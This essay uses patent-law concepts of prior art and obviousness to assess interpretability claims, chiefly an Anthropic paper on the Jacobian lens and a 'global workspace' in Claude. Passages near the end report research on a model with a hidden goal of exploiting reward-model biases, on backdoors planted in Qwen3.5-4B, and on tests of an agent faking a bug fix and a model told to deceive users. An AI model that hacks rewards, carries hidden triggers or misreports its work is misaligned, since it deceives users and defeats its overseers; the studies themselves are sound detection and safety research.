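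The word "feature" causes similar trouble in interpretability. "Toy Models of Superposition" alone considers three definitions: any function of the input, a property that people can interpret, and something a sufficiently large network would dedicate a neuron to. Suppose a team reports a "deception feature" in a model, and a year later another team finds a useful direction whose cosine similarity to the first is 0.6. If the first team never said how similar a direction has to be to count as the same feature, it can claim the new one as its own discovery, or deny that the two are the same if the new one turns out to detect sarcasm.

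Before anyone does further work, the judge can ask the team to name some borderline cases that the claim would cover and some that it would not. For the deception feature, these might include a direction with 0.6 similarity to the measured one, the same direction one layer later, and a group of neurons that fires on the same texts. If the team can't decide, the claim covers only the direction the team measured.

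### Experiments that nobody ran

Patent applicants may describe experiments they haven't done. Lawyers call these prophetic examples, and American practice is to write them in the present or future tense and keep the past tense for real experiments. In a 2019 article in *Science*, Janet Freilich and Lisa Larrimore Ouellette estimated that at least 17% of the examples in American chemistry and biology patents were prophetic. They then checked 100 patents that had only prophetic examples and were cited in scientific publications for a specific point. In 99 cases, the citation gave no clear sign that the experiment was imaginary.

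The Theranos patents show that a patent can claim far more than a company's product can do. In 2003 Elizabeth Holmes, the company's founder, applied for a patent on a wearable device that would monitor a patient's blood and deliver a drug. The patent office granted it in 2007 without requiring a working device. Theranos collected many more patents, which made it look more credible, while its blood tests remained unreliable. In 2022 a jury convicted Holmes of defrauding investors.

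Interpretability researchers rarely invent experiments, but their speculation can come to be cited as fact in the same way. One paper proposes that a mechanism "may" explain a behaviour, a second says that it "has been proposed to", and a third cites both as evidence that it does. The claim chart should therefore mark each element as measured, argued or proposed. A later paper that first measures a proposed element deserves credit for the measurement. When a company reports a mechanism in a closed model, outsiders, like Theranos's patent examiner, cannot test the claim themselves, however honest the company is. The company can help by repeating the experiment on an open model or by letting outside researchers run it on the closed one.

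### One result in several pieces

In the United States, a patent applicant can file a "continuation", a new application that relies on the description and date of an earlier one. Smucker tried to extend its sandwich patent with two "continuations of continuations", as Millemann calls them on The IP Law Blog, but the Federal Circuit upheld their rejection in 2005. Patent law also limits when an owner can get a second patent on an obvious variation of the first, partly because the second could prolong the monopoly. Frakes and Wasserman, in a proposal for the Hamilton Project, a policy programme in Washington, recommend limiting how often applicants can file again for the same invention.

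Researchers can also divide one result across several papers. Suppose a team publishes three papers, each on one behaviour in a different model, and each paper lists four elements. If three of the elements are the same in every paper, the separate charts list twelve elements but only six are distinct. The judge should put all three papers in one chart and count the team's earlier papers as prior art against its later ones.

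Dividing work into several papers can still be legitimate. The second and third papers may be useful replications, and a short paper can be easier to check than a long one.

### Asking for genius

Judges have also been too strict. In *Cuno v. Automatic Devices* (1941), the Supreme Court struck down a patent on a cordless car cigar lighter with a thermostat that cut off the current when the lighter was hot. The Court said a new device must reveal "the flash of creative genius". In a 1949 dissent, Justice Robert Jackson complained that the only valid patent was one the Court had not been able to get its hands on.

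Congress discarded the genius standard in 1952 by providing that the way someone made an invention can't count against patenting it. The Supreme Court later said the phrase "flash of creative genius" had been only rhetoric, but accepted that Congress had meant to abolish the test.

Researchers informally apply the same standard when they dismiss a finding as "just a sweep over layers". Meng and colleagues found the effect at the subject's last token with such a sweep. A judge can guard against this prejudice by writing down an assessment of the result before reading how the team got it.

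Fixed rules can be just as poor a substitute for judgement. In *In re Dembiczak* (1999), the patent office had rejected a claim to an orange plastic leaf bag with a pumpkin face. The earlier sources included ordinary leaf bags and instructions for making pumpkins out of paper bags. The Federal Circuit reversed the rejection because the office had not identified a specific suggestion to combine these sources, as the court's strict rule required before *KSR* loosened it. That rule made patents too easy to get. For a time, the same court also made them too hard to get by requiring every patentable process to involve a machine or transform something physical. In *Bilski v. Kappos* (2010), the Supreme Court kept that requirement as a useful clue but rejected it as the only test.

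Fixed rules for interpretability, such as "a method is new only if it beats a prompt" or "one old element makes the whole claim old", work better as reasons to look more closely than as final tests. When Liu and colleagues' novelty checker used a rule close to the second, it raised far more false alarms. A judge who departs from such a rule should explain why.

### How many patents are bad?

In a 1998 study of court decisions, John Allison and Mark Lemley found that judges and juries had held about 46% of the patents before them invalid. Very few patents reach a final decision on validity, and those that do tend to be close cases, so this rate can't be applied to patents in general. Owners seldom sue over worthless inventions, and the two sides usually settle when one clearly has the better case.

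Suppose 100 of 1,000 patents, or 10%, are invalid, and courts rule on 10 of the invalid ones and 12 of the 900 valid ones. Even if the courts decide every case correctly, they strike down 10 of 22, or 45%, which is more than four times the rate of invalidity among all the patents.

Figures from re-examinations have the same weakness. Between 1981 and 2007, the patent office cancelled all the claims in about 10% of standard re-examinations, changed some in 64% and confirmed them all in 26%. But people rarely request a re-examination without a reason, and in 2012 requests equalled only about 0.28% of the number of patents issued.

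Accusations of renaming are also a biased sample, because critics choose prominent papers that clearly resemble older work. Even if every charge in Casper's 2023 essay were right, the charges couldn't be used to estimate how much of interpretability is relabeling. A fair estimate would need a random sample, such as 50 papers from one year's conferences, with a claim chart for each.

### What each mistake costs

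A stricter judge of novelty will credit fewer old ideas as new but dismiss more new findings. How strict to be depends on how much harm each mistake does. Suppose that, of 100 findings, 30 are relabeled old ideas and 70 are new. Suppose also that wrongly crediting an old idea takes two weeks of other researchers' work, mainly in confusion and corrections, while wrongly dismissing a new finding takes eight, because the team drops it and somebody has to find it again. The last column swaps these two figures, as might suit patents, where a wrong grant can stop other people from working.

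| Judge | Old ideas credited | New findings dismissed | Cost for research (weeks) | Cost with a monopoly (weeks) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | 3 of 30 | 14 of 70 | 3 × 2 + 14 × 8 = 118 | 3 × 8 + 14 × 2 = 52 |
| Lenient | 12 of 30 | 2 of 70 | 12 × 2 + 2 × 8 = 40 | 12 × 8 + 2 × 2 = 100 |

The lenient judge does much better for research and the strict one for patents. The strict judge avoids nine wrong credits but makes twelve more wrong dismissals, so strictness is better only if a wrong credit does more than 12/9, or about 1.3 times, as much harm as a wrong dismissal. Someone who agrees with Casper that separate vocabularies cause a lot of duplicated work might think wrong credits are that harmful.

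The costs also determine how sure a judge should be in a single case. If *c* is the cost of a wrong credit and *d* the cost of a wrong dismissal, the judge should call a finding a relabeling only when the probability that it is one exceeds

$$\frac{d}{c+d}$$

With the research costs, that is 8/10, or 80%. With the monopoly costs, it is 20%.

A longer search can reduce both kinds of error. If it let the lenient judge catch 27 of the 30 relabelings and still dismiss only two new findings, the research time lost to errors would fall from 40 weeks to 22. Over 100 findings, the 18 weeks saved would cover about seven extra hours of searching on each, assuming a 40-hour week. Lemley argued in 2001 that the patent office was right to spend little on most applications because so few patents matter. A judge of research can likewise check most findings briefly and save the long search for those that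 other people are about to build on.

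## A full assessment of the Jacobian lens and Claude's "global workspace"

*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues at Anthropic, July 2026) reported that Claude has a small set of internal directions that it needs for reporting particular concepts when asked and for reasoning in several steps, but not for routine work such as continuing a text. The paper compared this set to the "global workspace" that some neuroscientists believe underlies conscious thought in people. Two of those neuroscientists called the finding a landmark. Other readers who saw headlines about consciousness wondered whether this was another claim to have read a model's mind.

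Restated in older terms, the paper makes five claims:

1. A researcher can estimate how a small change in an activation affects, on average, the words a model produces then and later, and can use that average to translate the activation into a ranked list of words. This method is the Jacobian lens.
2. In a model's middle layers, only about 25 of these word directions are active at once, and they account for a small part of the activation. Gurnee and colleagues call the set of activations that a few such directions can build the J-space.
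3. The active directions have five properties. The model can report them, instructions can change them, they carry unspoken steps of reasoning, many tasks can use the same one, and routine tasks don't need them.
4. The directions work like a global workspace.
5. Training a model to reflect on ethics when somebody interrupts it makes it behave better when nobody does. This is counterfactual reflection training.

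### One matrix more than the logit lens

A language model scores every possible next token by normalizing its last activation and multiplying it by a fixed matrix, $W_U$. The logit lens, which a blogger proposed in 2020, applies the same step to an activation from a middle layer, as if the remaining layers did nothing. This often works near the end of a model. Earlier layers may store a concept along a different direction from the one $W_U$ uses for it, and the top-scoring words then look like noise.

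The Jacobian lens corrects for the layers in between. A Jacobian is a table of rates that shows how much each entry of one list changes when somebody nudges each entry of another. Gurnee and colleagues computed the Jacobian of the final activation with respect to the activation at layer $\ell$. They averaged it over 1,000 prompts, over token positions $t$, and over every position $t'$ from $t$ onward:

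$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}_{\text{prompt},\,t,\,t' \ge t}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}\right] \qquad\qquad \text{lens}(h_\ell) = \text{softmax}\big(W_U\,\text{norm}(J_\ell h_\ell)\big)$$

Averaging over contexts separates a direction's general effect from its effect in one context. Suppose that in three contexts a direction raises the score of "spider" by 0.5, 0.3 and 0.4, and changes the score of "Tuesday" by 0.9, −0.8 and −0.1. In the first context it raises "Tuesday" more, but its average effect is 0.4 on "spider" and 0 on "Tuesday", so the lens associates it with "spider".

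The Jacobian lens differs from the logit lens by one matrix per layer, $J_\ell$. If $J_\ell$ is the identity matrix, the formula becomes $\text{softmax}(W_U\,\text{norm}(h_\ell))$, which is the logit lens.

The tuned lens, from 2023, also has a linear map for each layer, plus a constant. Each map is trained to predict the model's final output, which makes the lens good at guessing the answer but poor at showing how the model got there. Gurnee and colleagues tested a prompt where Claude had to identify Mars before answering "red", and found that 38% of the way through the layers, the tuned lens already ranked "red" first. The Jacobian lens showed "color", then "Mars", then "red". In the early layers, the tuned lens's advantage over the logit lens came entirely from its constant, which is the same for every input.

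### Charting the claims

Most entries in this claim chart follow Gurnee and colleagues' own account of earlier work, so someone defending one of the older papers might fill in a cell differently.

| Element | Logit lens | Tuned lens | Hernandez and colleagues | Li and colleagues | Earlier workspace proposals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Translates a middle-layer activation into words | Yes | Yes | Yes, for one relation at a time | Yes, with the logit lens | No |
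| One linear map per layer corrects for later layers | No | Yes, trained | No, one map per relation | No | No |
| The map is an averaged Jacobian | No | No | Yes | No | No |
| Changing a decoded hidden step changes the answer | No | No | No | Yes | No |
| The same few directions serve report and reasoning but not routine tasks | No | No | No | No | No |
| Compares a network to a global workspace | No | No | No | No | Yes |
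| Training on reflections improves behaviour without them | No | No | No | No | No |

Hernandez and colleagues averaged Jacobians over a few examples to get a map for a single relation. Their map for "plays the instrument", for example, turns a representation of Miles Davis into one of a trumpet. No single source contains the whole Jacobian lens, so it is new, but the tuned lens and the Hernandez paper together contain nearly all of it.

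Li and colleagues had already used the logit lens to find the unstated middle step of a two-step question, and had changed the answer by patching along the directions they decoded. *J-Space* (2026), an explainer on Hugging Face, points out that Anthropic's own prior art includes a paper that traced two-step reasoning and the planning of rhymes in Claude 3.5 Haiku. The general finding that models compute hidden steps that researchers can alter was therefore not new in 2026.

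The comparison with a workspace had precedents too. Some researchers had built networks with a workspace-like bottleneck. Urbina-Rodríguez and colleagues had found a "synergistic core" in the middle layers of language models, which they also connected to global workspace theory.

### Would a skilled practitioner have built the lens?

The tuned lens is the closest starting point because it has the same purpose and form as the Jacobian lens. The remaining problem is to translate middle-layer activations into words without jumping ahead to the answer. A practitioner who knew that the tuned lens jumps ahead would have had a reason to replace its map, which is trained to predict the output, with one that measures causes, and Hernandez and colleagues had shown how to make one. But if Gurnee and colleagues were the first to notice this fault, they deserve credit for identifying the problem as well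 as solving it.

A few choices remained, such as whether to count effects on later tokens and whether to take a mean or a median. Gurnee and colleagues tried several combinations and got fairly consistent results. The lens outperformed both older lenses with as few as 10 prompts. None of this suggests that constructing it took unusual skill or luck.

Some evidence suggests that the lens was not obvious. The tuned lens and the Hernandez paper had both been public since 2023, and the logit lens was popular despite its known weakness in early layers, yet three years passed before this combination appeared. But a delay is weaker evidence than a failed attempt, and researchers may have felt little need for a better lens. Gurnee and colleagues say that the logit lens captures much of the same structure, somewhat less reliably. The lens was probably obvious to build, though its results were harder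 to predict.

### Does the extra matrix help?

Gurnee and colleagues compared the lenses on six sets of prompts in which Claude has to work out a known concept that appears in neither the question nor the answer. The Jacobian lens ranked the hidden concept higher than the other lenses did on all six sets. Its lead over the logit lens was modest on two-step questions and word associations, and substantial on the other four sets, which included rhymes and arithmetic. On two-step questions, removing the Jacobian lens's direction for the hidden concept also disturbed Claude's output about twice as much as removing the direction given by either older lens.

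A more practical test used the model from Marks's experiment, in which auditors had looked for the model's secret goal. That goal was to exploit the biases of reward models, the systems that score answers during training. The Jacobian lens listed "reward" and "bias" among its top 25 words even on unrelated questions such as "What is 17 times 23?" The logit lens found neither word at the same positions.

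Claude's weights are closed, but Anthropic released the code, and outsiders have fitted the lens to open models. Neel Nanda replicated some of the findings on an open model for *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026), a collection of responses that Anthropic invited. *J-Space* gives an example from the 4-billion-parameter version of Gemma 3, which has 34 layers. Given "FACT: the animal that spins webs has", the Jacobian lens lists "spiders" from layer 21, while the logit lens lists "spider" only after layer 26. This is only one prompt, but the Jacobian lens does better in the layers where the theory predicts it should.

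Larger tests on open models have had more mixed results. In *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses*, Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin (2026) planted backdoors (hidden behaviours that a secret trigger switches on) in Qwen3.5-4B. They compared the weights before and after, and used different lenses to turn the changes into words. A good lens would rank a word naming the hidden behaviour near the top. In 10 of 12 settings, the Jacobian lens gave that word a better median rank across layers than the logit lens did. When they combined the layers, the Jacobian lens rarely ranked the word better than the logit lens, because it also promoted the same irrelevant words in many layers.

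A refinement called the J++-lens did better than the logit lens in all 12 settings and put a correct word in the top ten in 11 of them. Kola Ayonrinde and Jack Lindsey, who supervised the original paper, designed it to reduce noise in the average. It sorts activations into eight clusters, averages the Jacobian separately in each, and combines the results with weights fitted on questions whose hidden step is known. It also changes how the Jacobians are calculated. Its success suggests that averaging Jacobians is sound and that averaging them all together was crude, but credit for the improvement belongs to the later work.

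Davide and Collovà (2026), in *Knowing, and Saying It Only When Asked*, tested an Italian model, Minerva-7B, with prompts that contained false statements. In 25 cases the model repeated the falsehood even though the lens still showed the right answer in its middle layers. Removing the direction for the false word restored the right answer in 11 of them. Removing a random direction, an unrelated word's direction or the right answer's own direction restored it in none. This is good independent evidence that word directions affect what a model says, but much weaker evidence for the new matrix, because Davide and Collovà describe taking the direction from either the Jacobian lens or $W_U$ alone.

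### Are there really 25 ideas?

The vocabulary contains more tokens than an activation has entries, so there are many ways to write any activation as a sum of word directions. To get a meaningful count of the directions in an activation, Gurnee and colleagues added them one at a time and stopped when the next one improved the fit less than a random direction would. In the middle layers, they stopped at around 25. Those directions never explained more than 10% of an activation's variance beyond what random directions explained.

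Twenty-five directions represent fewer than 25 ideas, since "big", "large" and "bigger" each have their own direction. When Claude read a list of unrelated words, only about six of them showed up in the lens at any point, and only one or two in any single layer. When the words were all animals, nearly all 80 on the list appeared after the first few, including ones Claude had not yet read. The lens was evidently picking up the category, spread over the words that belong to it.

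The 10% figure also depends on the lens's dictionary, which has directions only for single tokens. "Blackmail" shows up as "black" and "photosynthesis" as "phot", and a concept with no short name may not show up at all. Gurnee and colleagues built an experimental extension for longer words and used it to find and alter hidden steps that the original lens missed. The figure shows at most that this lens can name a small part of an activation, and Claude may be able to put a larger part into words.

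### Five properties, unevenly supported

Claude's ability to report these directions is the least surprising property, because Gurnee and colleagues selected them for their effect on words. When asked to think of a sport and name it, Claude said "Soccer". After the researchers swapped the soccer and rugby directions, it said "Rugby".

A stricter version of the test started from concept directions found without the lens. The researchers split each direction into two parts, one that could be rebuilt from a few of the lens's word directions and a remainder. The first part held only 6% to 7% of the variance, but swapping it for another concept's brought the new concept into the model's top five outputs in 59% of trials, compared with 5% for the remainder. This shows that the effect is concentrated in a small part of the representation, but it doesn't remove the circularity, because the researchers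 still used the lens to make the split.

The second property is that Claude can load a concept on instruction. When Claude was told to concentrate on citrus fruits while copying a sentence about a painting, it copied the sentence correctly and the lens showed "orange" and "lemon". But an appendix reports that mentioning a concept in the prompt, with no instruction to think about it, worked almost as well. Calling the concept irrelevant reduced its presence well below that level, so instructions have some effect, but most of what looks like deliberate control could be priming.

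The evidence for hidden steps of reasoning is better. Claude completed "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is" with 8, and with 6 after the researchers exchanged "spider" for "ant". Across 50 such questions, the exchange produced the intended answer 70% of the time in Claude Sonnet 4.5. For an exchange to work, the researchers had to make it earlier in the network for the hidden concept than for the answer, by about 17% of the network's depth, as one would expect if the model uses the concept to compute the answer. This counts against the alternative explanation that the direction for "ant" contains some of the direction for "6".

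The researchers tested whether many tasks can use the same direction by applying one exchange to several questions. Replacing "France" with "China", for example, should change the capital, the language and the continent. They tried 16 kinds of question with 12 exchanges each, and the intended answer came first in 76 of 192 trials (40%), or 101 (53%) at double strength. At normal strength, the exchanges worked in 42 of 48 trials for countries, 34 of 96 for months and animals, and none of 48 for numbers. So the claim holds very well for countries but not at all for numbers. Claude may handle small numbers some other way, or the lens may have the wrong directions for them.

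The fifth property, that routine tasks don't need these directions, is the most important. Gurnee and colleagues gave Claude a passage in Spanish and replaced the "Spanish" direction with the "French" one. Claude then changed its answer from García Márquez to Victor Hugo when asked for a famous author in the passage's language, but it still continued the passage in Spanish. Similarly, Claude normally breaks lines at about the right width without any number appearing in the lens. Numbers do appear when somebody asks how long a line is, and exchanging them changes Claude's answer but not where it breaks the line.

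This result also answers part of the worry about circularity. In the external commentary, Patrick Butlin, Derek Shiller, Dillon Plunkett and Robert Long, who study the possibility of consciousness in AI, suggest that the directions may be unusually influential because the lens is built to find influential directions. Petrowitsch and colleagues summarize later work by Ostrow and colleagues that supports this concern. It found that the lens favours directions whose effects grow from layer to layer, which could explain much of the paper's evidence that Claude's later layers amplify these directions. But a direction chosen only for being influential should also disturb routine tasks, and these directions did not.

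The older account by Li and colleagues covers the hidden steps but makes no prediction about continuing a passage. The new account adds one, which an experiment can check. Butlin and colleagues write that neither they nor the Anthropic team expected the results. This doesn't count as surprise, because they wrote it afterwards and nobody had recorded a forecast.

It is hard to know which tasks are routine. When the researchers removed the ten strongest directions at every token, performance on two-step reasoning fell almost to zero, while judging sentiment and finding answers in a text were barely affected. Translation got much worse, though many people would call it routine for a language model. Gurnee and colleagues suggest that one could define a routine task as one the model can still do after the removal, but then no result could contradict the claim that routine tasks don't need these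 directions. They also concede that they can't predict which tasks will need them.

### What the word "workspace" adds

Global workspace theory holds that many specialized processes in the brain work separately, and that a person becomes conscious of something when it enters a shared store that all of them can read. Not much fits in the store at once, so contents compete for entry. The theory is mainly about access, meaning what a person can report and reason with. Gurnee and colleagues take no position on whether Claude has experiences.

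Butlin and colleagues separate three versions of the claim. The weakest is that some representations in the model are available for report and reasoning. A stronger version is that these representations form a single stream with shared machinery. The strongest is that the stream works as global workspace theory describes, with separate specialized processes that all receive its contents. Butlin and colleagues find strong evidence for the weakest version and suggestive evidence for the second. They don't object to the name "workspace", but they point out, as Gurnee and colleagues do, that the paper doesn't show specialized processes of the kind the theory requires.

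Evidence for shared machinery comes mainly from attention heads. The researchers found that 1% of the heads in the middle layers copy word directions between tokens unusually faithfully. Switching these heads off cut the rate at which Claude reported an artificially inserted concept from 54% to 9%, while switching off random heads did not reduce it. Butlin and colleagues still consider this inconclusive, because the published scores are averages and each head might carry only some of the directions.

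Competition is also only partly visible, since it seems to occur when Claude calculates but not when it simply holds concepts in mind. When Claude held two concepts in mind while copying a sentence, they appeared at the same tokens about as often as chance would predict. A concept and a sum in progress almost never appeared at the same tokens, and the answer to the sum reached the top of the lens in 72% of trials, compared with 95% when Claude only had to do the sum.

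In *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?*, Dehaene and Naccache (2026) make the strongest case for the finding's importance. Both neuroscientists helped develop the modern version of global workspace theory, and they call the result a landmark because the workspace-like division emerged from training without anyone designing it. They also list large differences from the brain. Claude has no cells dedicated to the workspace, no loops that sustain activity within a single pass through its layers, no body, and no lasting memory of its conversations. Their praise should count for less than their reservations, because they have an interest in seeing their theory succeed and they discussed the work with Lindsey while Anthropic was still writing it up.

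Their exchange with Anthropic is better evidence than their praise. In their first draft they objected that nobody had shown "ignition", the sudden all-or-nothing entry of content into the workspace, and they proposed experiments. Anthropic then blended the input for two countries in varying proportions. Claude's activations followed the blend smoothly in the early layers, but from about 38% of the way through the model they jumped to one country or the other. This fits the theory, but Janiak and colleagues had already reported similar jumps in middle layers. In Anthropic's own data, the rest of the activation eventually jumped as well, so ignition doesn't distinguish the word directions from it very clearly.

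Another of their suggestions led to a more distinctive result. In human studies, people can name something they have perceived only unconsciously, but they have trouble deliberately avoiding it. Anthropic gave Claude 63 sentences that hinted at something without naming it. One described a trip with croissants and the Louvre, and Claude was asked to name either the country or a different one. Removing the direction for "France" in the earlier part of the middle layers left naming almost intact but made Claude fail to avoid the word about five times as often. Few interpretability researchers would have thought of this test without the theory, so the "workspace" idea has been useful even if it turns out to describe Claude poorly.

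The name "global workspace" has had less influence on how others use the work. Within months, researchers had applied the lens to backdoors, multi-token phrases and the removal of unneeded layers. These uses have a clear nexus to the lens, but they would work just as well if Claude had no workspace. The press coverage has a nexus mainly to the word "consciousness".

### Reflections that nobody asks for

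If Claude reasons with the same directions it uses for speaking, then changing what it would say about a situation should change how it acts there. Gurnee and colleagues tested this on Claude Haiku 4.5. They stopped the model partway through each of 10,000 tasks and asked it a question such as "What's the most honest thing you can do right now?". The model could see 20 principles from Anthropic's constitution, the document that sets out how Claude should behave, when it wrote its reply. The researchers then removed the principles and trained the model on the replies alone.

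The researchers ran two tests without interrupting the model. In one, the model had to write a progress report after an agent failed to find a software bug and faked one. In the other, the model had hidden instructions to deceive a user. Another language model scored the answers from 0 (honest) to 1 (dishonest). The researchers also repeated both tests after removing the directions for ethical words that training had strengthened.

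| Test | Untrained | Trained | Untrained, directions removed | Trained, directions removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reporting a faked bug | 0.25 | 0.07 | 0.25 | 0.22 |
| Following deceptive instructions | 0.38 | 0.05 | 0.48 | 0.23 |

In the first test, removing the directions shrank the gap between the two models from 0.18 to 0.03, so those directions account for about 83% of the improvement. In the second, the trained model also became more dishonest, but so did the untrained one, so the gap shrank by only about 24%, from 0.33 to 0.25. The training worked in both tests, but the proposed explanation accounts for most of the effect only in the first.

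Two earlier methods resemble this one. Deliberative alignment trains models on answers produced with the help of written principles. Work on "implicit chain-of-thought" had shown that training on written reasoning can improve a model's answers even when it no longer writes the reasoning out. A practitioner who knew both might well have tried training on ethical reflections, but it is less clear that they would have expected it to work, because nobody showed the model how to behave in the tasks themselves. We also need to rule out the simpler explanation that training on thousands of honest paragraphs makes a model more honest, whatever question came before them.

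### Verdicts

The verdicts keep novelty and obviousness apart from the strength of the evidence.

| Claim | Verdict | Experiment that could change it |
|---|---|---|
| Jacobian lens | New, but probably obvious to build. Well supported on Claude, with mixed results on open models. | Run the logit, Jacobian and J++ lenses on the same hidden-step questions in ten open models. If the logit lens does as well at its best layer, the new matrix is a minor refinement. |
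| J-space | A new measurement. The directions are real, but their number and share depend on the lens's vocabulary. | Add directions for thousands of phrases and measure again. If the share of variance keeps rising, the small size is a product of the dictionary. |
| Five properties | Hidden steps were known. The split between flexible and routine tasks is new, was not obvious, and is the paper's best finding. | Have outsiders sort 50 new tasks into flexible and routine before anyone removes the directions. If both groups suffer equally, the finding fails. |
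| "Global workspace" | The comparison was already public. It is a fair loose analogy and a productive one, but the full theory is unproven for Claude. | Switch off the heads that carry one topic's directions and test other topics. If arithmetic and writing rely on separate heads, there is no single workspace. |
| Reflection training | New, and perhaps not obvious. Promising, but tested on one model, with an explanation that fits one test much better than the other. | Train a second model on the same reflections as ordinary documents, detached from the tasks. If it becomes just as honest, the interruptions add nothing. |
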